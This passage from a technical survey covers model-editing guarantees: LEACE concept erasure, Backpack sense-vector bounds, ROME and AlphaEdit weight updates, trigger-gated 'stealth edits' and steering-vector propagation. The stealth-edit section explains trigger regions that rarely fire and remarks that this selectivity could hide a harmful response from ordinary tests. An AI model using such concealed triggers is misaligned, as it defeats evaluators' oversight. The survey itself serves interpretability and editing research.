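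*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead learns concepts at selected transformer layers and passes summaries of them to the part that makes the prediction. The effect of editing a concept in the middle of a transformer is exact only up to the next nonlinear step. Backpack models avoid this problem because their sense vectors also combine linearly into logits.

### Erasing a concept from a vector

Researchers can also try to erase a concept from the vectors a model already computes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact method for making a concept useless to linear predictors, which score a vector by a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant. The method ensures that the average vector is the same for every class, for example for texts about men and texts about women. Equivalently, no entry of the vector covaries with the class label.

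The proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average vector. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at the average score. If all classes have the same average vector, the average score is also the same for every class, so a predictor that always gives this score, regardless of the vector, does at least as well.

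To meet the condition, LEACE subtracts the mean and rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part of each rescaled vector that correlates with the label, undoes the rescaling on that part, and subtracts it from the original vector. Of all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, this one meets the condition with the smallest average squared change. For two classes, it removes at most one direction.

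Take four equally likely vectors, two in each class:

| | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (0, 3) and (0, −3) |
| Class B | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

Before the edit, the first entry identifies the class. LEACE replaces it with its average, 0, and both classes then have an average vector of (0, 0), so no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected cross-entropy than a constant guess. But a nonlinear classifier can still identify the class every time by squaring the second entry, which gives 9 for class A and 1 for class B.

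Even some linear rules still work if success is measured differently. "Answer A if the second entry is above 2" is right on three of the four vectors, while a constant guess is right on two. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because counting errors is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above another. If one class scores 3, −1, −1 and −1 and the other always scores 0, both average 0, but the second class ranks higher in three out of four comparisons.

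The guarantee also concerns an average over a distribution of inputs, so it can fail when the inputs change. If users stopped sending inputs that produce (1, −3), every erased vector in class A would be (0, 3), and a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly. The edit guarantees for every input only that the first entry of the erased vector is 0. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they may recover the concept from the other entries. To address this, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, but the theorem still covers only linear predictors at each one.

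Later work extends the linear method without changing this limit. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering a model away from a concept is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that meets the same condition as LEACE while preserving the covariance between the vectors and a label needed for the task.

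Protection against nonlinear classifiers requires the whole distribution of vectors to be the same for every class, not just the average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this largely an open problem. Testing for it is also difficult, because a poorly trained classifier can miss information that is still there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) kept the best of ten classifier runs on each erased representation and found some information that earlier classifiers had failed to learn to detect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear classifiers that requires the erased vector to be statistically independent of the concept, and the original vector to be recoverable from the erased vector and the concept together. Training may meet these conditions only approximately, and independence,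 like LEACE's condition, holds only for a given distribution.

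## Why can the effect of scaling a sense vector be bounded in every context?

In the Backpack language model of Hewitt and colleagues, only linear steps and the softmax come after the sense vectors. Scaling one of these vectors can therefore change each logit by only a limited amount, and the limit is the same for every prompt. In a transformer, by contrast, later nonlinear layers may recover a concept after an edit erases it from the internal vectors.

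### How a Backpack computes its logits

A Backpack has k fixed sense vectors, usually 16, for each token in its vocabulary. Each sense favours a different group of words and does not match a dictionary meaning. For "science", one sense favours "fiction" and "denial", while another favours "replication" and "citation".

To predict the next token, a transformer reads the prompt and computes a weight α(ℓ, j) for sense number ℓ of the token at position j. The model then adds up all the sense vectors, multiplied by their weights:

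o = sum over all j and ℓ of α(ℓ, j) × C(xⱼ, ℓ)

Here xⱼ is the token at position j and C(xⱼ, ℓ) is its sense vector number ℓ. The output matrix turns o into logits. If e(w) is the row for token w,

logit of w = e(w) · o = sum over all j and ℓ of α(ℓ, j) × [e(w) · C(xⱼ, ℓ)].

The quantity in square brackets is the sense's projection on w. It is fixed, so context can only change its weight. The weights come from a softmax, so they are never negative and, for each sense number, they sum to one over the positions in the prompt.

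A Backpack does not normalise o before the output matrix, because normalising it would make the last step nonlinear. However, in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained a 134-million-parameter version and found that the missing normalisation could destabilise training.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose we multiply sense ℓ of token x by λ, so that λ = 0 removes it and λ = 0.5 halves it. Let a be the total weight on this sense, summed over every place where x appears in the text so far. Then

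change in the logit of w = −(1 − λ) × a × [e(w) · C(x, ℓ)].

The transformer that computes the weights takes token embeddings as input and never uses the sense vectors, so a is the same before and after the edit. It also lies between 0 and 1, because the weights for sense ℓ are never negative and sum to one over the whole text. The logit of w therefore moves by at most

|1 − λ| × |e(w) · C(x, ℓ)|

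on every prompt, however often x appears. It also always moves in the same direction, since a is never negative. If x is absent, a is zero and the edit has no effect at all. The earlier bounds on probabilities apply too, with r equal to |1 − λ| times the gap between the sense's largest and smallest projections.

When you edit the same sense number in many tokens, the largest bound for any single token covers all the edits, because the weights for that sense number still sum to one. The direction of the effect may then depend on which tokens appear. Bounds for different sense numbers add up, because each sense number has its own weights that sum to one.

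In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) checked the arithmetic on trained models by removing the ten largest contributions to a logit, one at a time, at 300 positions in a text. The predicted and actual changes in the logit differed by about one part in a million. When they put a small nonlinear network between the weighted sum and the output matrix of an ordinary Backpack, the median error rose to 48%.

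### What the edit has to leave alone

The bound applies only if the edit changes the stored sense vector and nothing else. In the original Backpack, a shared feed-forward network generates all the sense vectors from the token embeddings, so changing that network could alter the senses of every token. The model also uses the same embeddings for input and output, so changing a token's embedding would alter its senses, its logit and, wherever the token appears, the weights on the sense vectors.

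A developer can avoid this by computing all 50,257 × 16 = 804,112 sense vectors once, saving them in a table and editing a single entry. The full table contains about 620 million numbers, while the shared network has 46 million parameters. Storing only the edited entries separately takes much less space.

Each entry belongs to a token, so an edit to "nurse" does not apply to "Nurse" or "nurses". A word that the model splits into several tokens has no senses of its own, and editing one of those tokens affects every other word that contains it.

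### An example

Suppose one sense of "nurse" has a projection of 2 on "she" and −1 on "he". Removing it lowers the log-odds of "she" over "he" by at most 3, which divides the odds by at most e³, or about 20. The actual effect depends on the weight. If the odds were 10 to 1 before the edit:

| Total weight on the sense | Change in "she" logit | Change in "he" logit | Odds divided by | Odds after the edit |
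|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 1.35 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 | −2 | +1 | 20 | 1 to 2 |

The edit never raises the odds, but it may leave the bias unchanged or reverse it. It also pushes towards "he" when the nurse in the text is a woman.

The direction of the effect is fixed for logits and for the odds between two tokens, but not for the probability of a single token. If an edit lowers one token's logit slightly and its competitors' logits a lot, that token becomes more likely.

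### What the bound leaves open

The transformer sets the weight each sense receives, and the proof doesn't establish when that weight will be large, so the worst case can be far from what happens in practice. For sense 10 of "nurse", Hewitt and colleagues list scores of +11.6 for "She" and −11.4 for "he". If these are the projections at full weight, removing the sense could divide the odds of "She" over "he" by up to e²³, or about 10 billion. A bound that loose barely constrains the probabilities. At a weight of 2%, removing the sense would divide the odds by about 1.6.

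One can calculate the exact effect for a single prompt by running the model and reading off the weight. A tighter bound for all prompts would need a proof that the weight stays small, and that proof would have to deal with the attention and feed-forward blocks of the transformer that computes the weight.

The bound also does not show that one sense accounts for all of the model's preference for "she". Other senses of "nurse" may favour "she", and so may other words in the prompt. Removing all 16 senses of "nurse" would not stop the word from influencing the answer, because its embedding would still enter the transformer and could shift weight towards other words' senses that favour "she".

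The bound also applies only when the original and edited models are given the same preceding text. Once the edited model samples a different token, that token adds its own senses and changes the weights on all the other senses. A bound on a whole response therefore has to add up the possible changes at each step, as with fixed logit shifts.

### Reducing gender bias

The gender stereotypes mentioned earlier were in sense 10 of many profession nouns. Hewitt and colleagues tested 40 such nouns in 13 sentence templates, such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt, they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1. Removing sense 10 reduced the average score from 4.34 to 2.88. Scaling it instead by a factor chosen separately for each profession, using five other templates, reduced the average to 2.16.

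For comparison, they edited an ordinary transformer by removing an estimated gender direction from the embedding of each profession noun. The transformer's bias score fell only from 7.02 to 6.72, and tuning how much of the direction to remove did not help. This edit has to pass through every nonlinear layer, so the comparison favours the Backpack. The Backpack was also less biased to begin with, for reasons they could not explain, and they trained only one model of each kind at this size. The Backpack still scored 2.16 after its edit, so some bias remained even in these simple sentences.

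Skianis and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly trained Backpacks, 20 professions and six templates. From each noun, they removed the sense that most separated "he" from "she". In a model with 170 million parameters, the average gap between the two pronouns' log-probabilities fell from 1.74 to 1.20, which lowered the odds from about 5.7:1 to 3.3:1. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, changed by less than 0.004.

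Results in Chinese were less consistent. Sun and Hewitt gave senses to single characters, although most Chinese words for professions have two or more characters. Removing one sense from one character reduced the bias score for "soldier" from 58.1 to 21.3, but for "teacher" only from 4.7 to 3.7. Removing that sense from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Sun and Hewitt suspect that some gender information is spread over several senses.

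### Changing facts

The same architecture allows edits other than scaling. Replacing a stored sense C with C + ΔC changes the logit of w by a × [e(w) · ΔC], where a is again between 0 and 1.

Hewitt and colleagues used such an edit to associate "MacBook" with HP instead of Apple. They subtracted the part of each "MacBook" sense vector that points along the output vector of "Apple" and added a corresponding amount of the output vector of "HP". If those two output vectors were perpendicular, the edited senses would no longer affect the logit of "Apple" on any prompt, whatever their weights. Other words in the prompt, such as "iPhone", could still raise that logit. In the sample texts, the model wrote about HP's computers, but the researchers did not measure how often the edit succeeded.

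*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the choice of senses. Its method, sense finetuning, starts from one simple sentence for each change, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". From roughly 800,000 senses, it selects about 10 that receive more weight in this sentence than in ordinary text, and adjusts them by gradient descent. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", it changed senses of the token "aur" so that they made the two tokens that spell "Yaren" more likely.

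They tested it on capitals, company heads, stereotypes, pronouns, recent facts and verb agreement. For capitals, success meant giving the right one a probability of at least 20% in a longer and more natural paragraph. They also capped how much the average loss on general text could rise, a kind of limit that a later section covers. The table shows how many percentage points the average success rate rose from its starting value, which was 29.6% for the Backpack and 40.2% for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer. LoRA is a common training method that adds small trained matrices to selected weight matrices.

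| Allowed rise in loss | Backpack, senses | Backpack, all weights | Backpack, LoRA | GPT-J with Backpack's changes | GPT-J, all weights | GPT-J, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.001% | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

On the Backpack, sense finetuning had the highest average gain under every cap. Under the strictest cap, it gained an average of 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the next-best method. Most of that gain came from pronouns (12.0 points) and verb agreement (10.6). Capitals improved by 2.6 points and recent facts by 0.2.

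An edited sense has the same kind of effect wherever it receives weight, including in texts where the edit should not apply. The researchers therefore also tested such texts, for example paragraphs about a city that isn't the capital. Under the loosest cap, sense finetuning raised the average loss on these texts from 24.8 to 27.0, while training all the weights left it almost unchanged. Under the strictest cap, sense finetuning caused no measurable harm.

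### Passing the edit to a larger model

GPT-J has no sense vectors, but it uses the same tokens as the Backpack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore ran the Backpack alongside it and added the effect of the edit to GPT-J's logits:

new GPT-J logits = GPT-J logits + β × (edited Backpack logits − original Backpack logits)

They chose β as close to 1 as the cap on loss allowed. Under the strictest cap, this raised GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best method that trained GPT-J directly. Under the two looser caps, at least one method that trained GPT-J directly did better. Running the edited and original Backpacks together takes little more computation than running one, because both use the same weights α.

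The bound carries over to GPT-J because the added term depends only on the Backpack. Each of the 16 sense numbers contributes at most the largest absolute projection on w of any edited token's change ΔC. The sum of these 16 values, times |β|, limits how far the edit can move GPT-J's logit for w, apart from any constant added to every logit, which does not affect the probabilities. GPT-J's nonlinear layers do not weaken this limit, because the term is added after them. The same construction would work for any larger model with the same vocabulary. The guarantee only limits how far the logits move, so GPT-J may still produce the old answer.

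### Negative weights

A Backpack can give a sense a weight near zero but not a negative one. The differential Backpack of Skianis and colleagues allows negative weights by computing two sets of softmax weights and subtracting g times the second from the first, where g is a number learned for each sense. The total weight a then lies between −g and 1, so the bound still holds if we multiply it by g whenever g is above 1. With 16 senses per token, g averaged 0.84 to 0.88, but in a model with four, it reached 2.15 for one sense.

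Scaling a sense vector no longer moves a given logit in the same direction in every context. In a sentence about finance, the model gave the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50, so removing that sense would raise the logit of "river". In another sentence the weight might be positive, and removing the sense would lower that logit.

Skianis and colleagues also tried "suppression", which restores the fixed direction by replacing each weight on the chosen sense with minus its absolute value. Negative weights stay the same and positive ones change sign, so the edit can only push against the sense, by at most twice its projection. In the 170-million-parameter models, suppression reduced the gender gap from 1.92 to 1.16 in the differential Backpack and from 1.74 to 1.19 in the ordinary one, and it disturbed other words about a third as much in the differential model as in the ordinary one. At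 70 million parameters, the ordinary model had the better trade-off. They tested one trained model of each kind at each size.

### Size and cost

The original Backpack had 170 million parameters and a perplexity of 20.1, about the same as the 20.2 of a transformer with 124 million. A transformer of that smaller size computed the weights on its senses, and most of the other 46 million parameters produced the senses. The Backpack took about 1.4 times as long to run as the transformer it matched and did worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). When Skianis and colleagues trained models of equal size, with about 350 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 18.0, compared with 20.5 for the ordinary Backpack and 20.0 for the differential one.

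Later work has also reused existing models. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) adapts an English Backpack to other languages. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary transformer, into a Backpack. Its perplexity rose from 25 to at least 196, even in versions trained to imitate the original.

Steerling-8B, the concept-based model described earlier, has 8 billion parameters and a similar linear readout. However, its concepts do not belong to particular words, so the absence of a word from the context cannot guarantee that an edit has no effect.

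Cruz and Aji had more success when they left the transformer unchanged and added to its final vector a weighted sum of sense vectors, multiplied by one learned number, the gate. The same proof applies, with the bound multiplied by the absolute value of the gate. Their models had up to 1.7 billion parameters and kept the original's performance, but the senses contributed only about 1.5% to 1.7%. Removing all the senses would leave exactly the original transformer, so this cannot remove a skill the transformer already had.

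## What do weight edits inside a transformer guarantee?

An edit to a weight matrix in the middle of a transformer can affect the model's output on any prompt. Simple algebra gives the edit's effect on the edited layer's output, but not on the model's final output.

### A feed-forward layer as a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a memory. The first matrix and the nonlinear function produce a vector k, called the key. W maps k to the value v = Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream.

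Their evidence came from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, such as "Space Needle", and then restored parts of the original computation. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Their editing method, ROME, makes W return a new value v\* for one chosen key k\*, for example to move the Space Needle to Paris:

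new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all changes that give k\* its new value, this one disturbs the sampled keys least in total squared error. Multiplying the added term by any other key k gives the change in that key's value:

change = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is the share of the change written for k\* that also applies to k. If C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), the key k = (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. The key (0, 1) gets none, and (−0.6, 0.8) gets 60% in the opposite direction.

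C shifts the leak away from directions that are common in ordinary text. Suppose k\* = (1, 1). With the identity matrix in place of C, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each receive 50% of the change made at k\*. If the first entry is usually larger, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, (1, 0) receives only 10% but (0, 1) receives 90%.

The formula also gives a deviation bound for every prompt. Normalisation limits the length of the vector that enters the block, so no key can be longer than a length B that can be calculated from the weights. The share is therefore at most B × ‖C⁻¹k\*‖ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). This bound applies only to the output of one layer, and B may far exceed the length of any key that real prompts produce. The change always lies along the same line, so for later layers the edit acts like a steering vector whose strength and sign depend on the prompt.

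Even the intended change is only approximate on real prompts. The key for a subject depends on the words before it, so Meng and colleagues set k\* to the subject's average key over 50 random openings. A prompt whose key differs from that average usually receives a little more or less than the full intended change.

### Projecting the update away from stored keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead require the update to have no effect on a stored set of keys. They place these keys side by side in a matrix K₀ and find the directions in which none of them has any component. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions, so PK₀ = 0. Using ΔP as the update then gives

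(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The edited matrix provably returns the old value for every stored key and, because the matrix is linear, for every weighted sum of stored keys. The proof does not cover other keys.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only stored key. The update can then act only along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6).

| Key | Share received from the original edit | Share received after the projection |
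|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8), the stored key | 60% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 0% | −75% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 80% | 125% |

The stored key is now safe, but (0, 1), which previously had no change, now has a large one. The largest share that any key of length 1 can receive has also risen from 100% to 125%.

If (0, 1) must stay unchanged too, no edit is possible. Every key in this example is a weighted sum of (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), so an update that gives zero on both gives zero on every key. In any number of dimensions, if the keys of all inputs span the space, only the zero update leaves all their values unchanged. A finite set of prompts can prove this for a real model if it produces as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries.

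Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, far more facts than a key has entries. They look for unused directions among the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvalue of zero means that no stored key has a component in that direction. The eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treat any value up to 0.01 as zero. If none is exactly zero, the stored keys span the space, and the exact version of the method would allow no edit.

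The cut-off makes edits possible, but it preserves the stored keys' values only approximately. If K₀K₀ᵀ is a plain sum over the stored keys, each key can have a component of length up to 0.1 in the directions that the edit uses, so its value can change by up to a tenth of the largest factor by which Δ stretches a vector. If K₀K₀ᵀ were instead an average over the 100,000 keys, the same cut-off would allow components of length up to about 32.

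The proof also concerns keys, and a prompt has a key at every token position. The update has to give zero at every position that affects the model's answer, not only at the subject's name, for that answer to stay the same. Facts changed by earlier edits have weaker protection because the method only penalises changes to their values.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edits succeeded 98.9% of the time, but the score for leaving closely related facts alone fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many edits at once, the score fell to 51.6%. The projection therefore reduces the damage considerably, but much of it remains. This is consistent with the proof, because the keys of the related facts need not lie in the span of the stored keys.

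Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same score, 69.0%. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. The method's advantage did not carry over uniformly to newer models. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the guarantee covers only the fixed sample of keys from which P was computed.

Another kind of update has a proof that covers every key but guarantees much less. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply W by an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect vectors. They prove that this preserves W's norm and its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest nonzero one. The multiplication also preserves each value's length, but it can change the value's direction completely. For example, multiplying W by −1 would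 satisfy the guarantee and reverse every value.

### Is there a fixed budget of edits?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that locality and generalisation conflict by a calculable amount. "Generalisation" here means only that the edited key receives exactly its new value, and doesn't cover paraphrases.

The theorem assumes that a layer stores n features under keys with d entries each, and that n is greater than d. The keys must be nearly perpendicular, with dot products no larger than c/√d in absolute value, and there is a similar limit on the sum of their squares. According to the theorem, any edit that gives one key its new value changes the values of the others by an average of at least

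(c/√d) × (1 − d/n) × size of the written change.

Guo starts from the ROME update with C equal to the identity and looks for a correction that cancels the leaks without affecting the edited key. Each row of the correction has d − 1 free numbers and must satisfy n − 1 conditions, one for each other key. Since there are more conditions than free numbers, Guo concludes that n − d keys keep their original leak.

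That step is invalid because the conditions can overlap. A counterexample has four keys in three dimensions: (0, 0, 1) and three keys of length 1 in the horizontal plane, 120 degrees apart. Their dot products are 0 or −0.5, so they meet the assumptions with c = √3/2. According to the theorem, an edit to the vertical key must change the others by at least 12.5% on average, but the simple update doesn't change them at all. The proof also treats an upper limit on the dot products as a lower limit, and it doesn't show that a correction cannot shrink the remaining leaks.

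A similar result does hold if the keys point in random directions. The other keys then almost certainly span the space, and even the best least-squares edit typically leaks about √((1 − d/n)/d) of the written change. With Guo's figures for Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096 and n = 2.1d), that is 1.1%, close to the theorem's 0.9%.

These figures may not describe a real edit. The residual stream has a width of 4,096, but the keys that ROME edits in this model have 11,008 entries. That exceeds the roughly 8,600 features implied by Guo's ratio, so the condition that n exceeds d would fail. Keys in trained models also aren't random, and leaks may concentrate on related facts.

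Guo adds up the leaks from successive edits until they reach a tolerance of 0.1, which gives a budget of about 13 edits for Llama-2 7B. Tolerances between 0.05 and 0.15 would give budgets from 6 to 19. Guo set the tolerance at the level where the model measurably begins to forget trivia, so some of the agreement with experiments comes from that choice. Adding up the leaks also assumes that they are all in the same direction. If their directions were random, the total would grow with the square root of the number of edits, and the budget would be about 160.

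In Guo's experiments with ROME, the model retained 90.8% of 5,000 trivia facts after 10 edits and 84.1% after 15, roughly as predicted. With MEMIT, which spread the edits over three layers, retention was 90.4% after 15 edits and 83.7% after 25, although the formula gave a limit of 38. Fang and colleagues report that Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit. The models and tests differ, but 13 edits is clearly not a general limit. The simpler spanning argument does carry over to real models, wherever the keys span the space.

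### Edits with a trigger

The spanning argument applies only to updates that are linear in the key. An edit with a threshold can ignore small overlaps completely.

*Aging with GRACE* (2022) describes a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry contains a key, a replacement value and a radius. If an input's activation lies within the radius of a stored key, the layer uses the replacement value. Otherwise, it runs as before. When a new edit falls near an existing entry with the same answer, the method enlarges that entry's radius. If the answers differ, it splits the region between the two entries.

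Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, achieve a similar effect with ordinary network operations. Their "jet-pack" block subtracts a fixed average from the residual vector and scales the result to length 1, giving a vector x. For a trigger prompt whose vector is t, the block adds

u × ReLU(gain × (x · t − 1 + θ))

to the residual stream, where u is a vector trained to produce the desired answer. With their setting of θ = 0.005, the ReLU turns on only when x is within about 5.7 degrees of t. Everywhere else it returns exactly zero.

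This gives an exact guarantee for the whole model. If no trigger fires at any position in a text, the later layers receive the same vectors as before, so the output probabilities are identical. Proving this doesn't require bounding what the later layers do. Anyone running the model can also record whether any trigger fired, and if none did, the edit provably did not affect that output.

Sutton and colleagues also edit models "in place" by overwriting an existing neuron. These edits have no such exact guarantee, because the model loses the old neuron on every prompt. Many models also use smooth activation functions that only approach zero. Still, one edit to Llama 3 8B raised perplexity by only 0.07% on average, compared with 3.6% for ROME.

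### How often an unrelated prompt fires the trigger

The guarantee says nothing about which prompts fall inside the trigger region. Sutton and colleagues prove a bound on how often this happens for prompts drawn at random. It depends on the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' vectors, a measure of how rarely two of them point in nearly the same direction:

n = −1 − log₂ q

For vectors of length 1, q is the probability that two independently drawn prompts have a dot product of at least 2(1 − θ)² − 1. At θ = 0.005, this means that they are within about 11.5 degrees of each other. The theorem states that

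probability of firing ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2) = √q.

If a random prompt fires the trigger with probability p, two independent random prompts both fire it with probability p². Both prompts are then within 5.7 degrees of the trigger, so they are within about 11.5 degrees of each other. Two independent random prompts are that close with probability q, so p² cannot exceed q.

| Intrinsic dimension | Bound on the probability of firing |
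|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 16.7 (GPT-J, layer 18) | 0.22% |
| 20 | 0.07% |
| 30 | 0.002% |

The theorem assumes that the trigger is fixed and that the test prompts are drawn independently from one distribution. Its guarantee is therefore statistical and does not hold for every prompt. A user who types the trigger prompt, for example, will activate the edit every time. The percentages are also estimates, because they depend on an intrinsic dimension that was estimated from samples.

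The bound applies to one trigger at one position in a text. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.07% on Wikipedia text. Summed over 10,000 triggers, it comes to 7, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. A long text raises the sum further, since each trigger can fire at many positions. However, in tests with 10,000 edits installed, the false-positive rate was zero on Wikipedia text and at most 0.08% on 10,877 other prompts from the dataset used for the edits.

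The same selectivity could let someone hide a harmful response in a model where ordinary tests are unlikely to find it.

### Similar words and similar meanings

A useful edit should also work when someone rephrases the question, so the trigger region has to include paraphrases and exclude unrelated prompts. But distance between activations is a poor guide to meaning. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the activation for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can lie closer to the one for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the one for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of".

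One experiment compared each of 500 edit prompts with one paraphrase and one unrelated prompt that shared many of its words. The unrelated prompt was closer to the edit prompt than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2 7B and 10% for GPT-2 XL. In those cases, any radius around the edit prompt that is large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the unrelated prompt.

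To fix this, PENME trains a small network to map the activations into a new space, where paraphrases are close together and unrelated prompts are further apart. On new examples, an unrelated prompt was still closer to the edited prompt than a paraphrase in 6.4% of cases for T5-small, down to 2.8% for GPT-2 XL and zero for Llama-2 7B.

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, separate where an edit applies, its "address", from what it writes. Each edit has a learned address vector and a gate, which is exactly zero when the match between the address and the current key is below a threshold. If every gate is zero, the layer's output is the same as before the edits. They train the addresses on paraphrases and on difficult counterexamples, such as a question about the employer of a person whose birthplace was edited.

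The table shows results for Llama-2 7B on CounterFact, a set of false facts for testing edits. Locality is the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the model's output stayed the same. The two studies used different numbers of edits and scored answers differently, so only results within a study are directly comparable.

| Method | Study | Edits | Locality | Success on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
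| GRACE | Rizwan and colleagues | 2,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| PENME | Rizwan and colleagues | 2,000 | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| GRACE | Li and colleagues | 839 | 97.2% | 0.3% |
| ALOE | Li and colleagues | 839 | 98.2% | 28.9% |

GRACE's regions were so small that they excluded almost all other prompts, but they also excluded nearly every paraphrase. PENME recognised most paraphrases but changed the output on 13% of the prompts it should have left alone. This trade-off between locality and generalisation is different from Guo's, and better training can improve both properties.

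Across three models and three datasets, ALOE's locality ranged from 98.1% to 100%, but it succeeded on only 21.7% to 47.2% of paraphrases. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests and 0.057 for paraphrases, so most failures occurred because the edit never switched on. Without the step that sets the gates' thresholds, locality fell by 96.5 percentage points.

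These locality figures come from sampled prompts. Proving that a gate stays closed for every out-of-scope prompt would require a formal rule for which prompts are out of scope and a bound on the activations any of them can produce in the layers before the edit.

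## Can the effect of a steering vector be bounded through the remaining layers?

A steering vector has no trigger, so it changes the computation on every prompt. A guarantee about its effect has to account for how that change propagates through all the later layers. Upper bounds on the final effect exist, but they are far too loose to be useful for ordinary transformers.

### How a fixed change becomes a variable one

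Steering adds the same vector, γv, to the residual stream h at one layer on every input. Later blocks only add to the stream, so γv is still part of the sum when it reaches the final normalisation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

logits = W × normalise(h + γv + R)

where W is the output matrix and R is the sum of the outputs of all later blocks. R depends on both the prompt and the steering, because each of those blocks reads the altered stream.

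Each block first normalises its input vector, dividing it by its standard deviation, so the same shift has a larger effect when the standard deviation is small. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that, ignoring the learned scale, a shift of length c changes the normalised vector by at most c/s, where s is the smaller of the input's standard deviations before and after the shift. If c is 1, the limit is 0.5 when s is 2, but 10 when s is 0.1.

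Attention then compares positions with dot products. Suppose steering adds γv at every position, and ignore normalisation and position encodings. If q is the query at the current position and k is the key at an earlier one, their score changes from q · k to

(q + a) · (k + b) = q · k + a · k + q · b + a · b

where a and b are the results of multiplying γv by the query and key matrices. The last two terms are the same for every earlier position, so the softmax cancels them. The term a · k remains, and it moves attention towards positions whose keys point along a. Which positions those are depends on the text.

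In the feed-forward block, raising a ReLU's input by 1 raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −5.

### The composition theorem

Lipschitz constants offer one way to bound the total effect. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can scale the difference between two inputs. For a matrix, this is the most it can stretch any vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. For the softmax it is 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) measured a factor of 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2, so real inputs can come close to the limit. The constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

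Andric uses this to compare an original network with an altered copy. Suppose that block i of the copy differs from block i of the original by at most εᵢ on every possible input, and that both have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ. Then, for every input,

final difference ≤ sum over i of εᵢ × (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j).

The proof follows the difference D from block to block. Block i magnifies the difference that reaches it by at most Lᵢ, and the alteration to that block adds at most εᵢ, so

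new D ≤ Lᵢ × old D + εᵢ.

Applying this to every block gives the sum. If three blocks have constants 2, 3 and 4 and each has an error of 0.1, D is at most 0.1 after the first block, 0.4 after the second and 1.7 after the third. Andric also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

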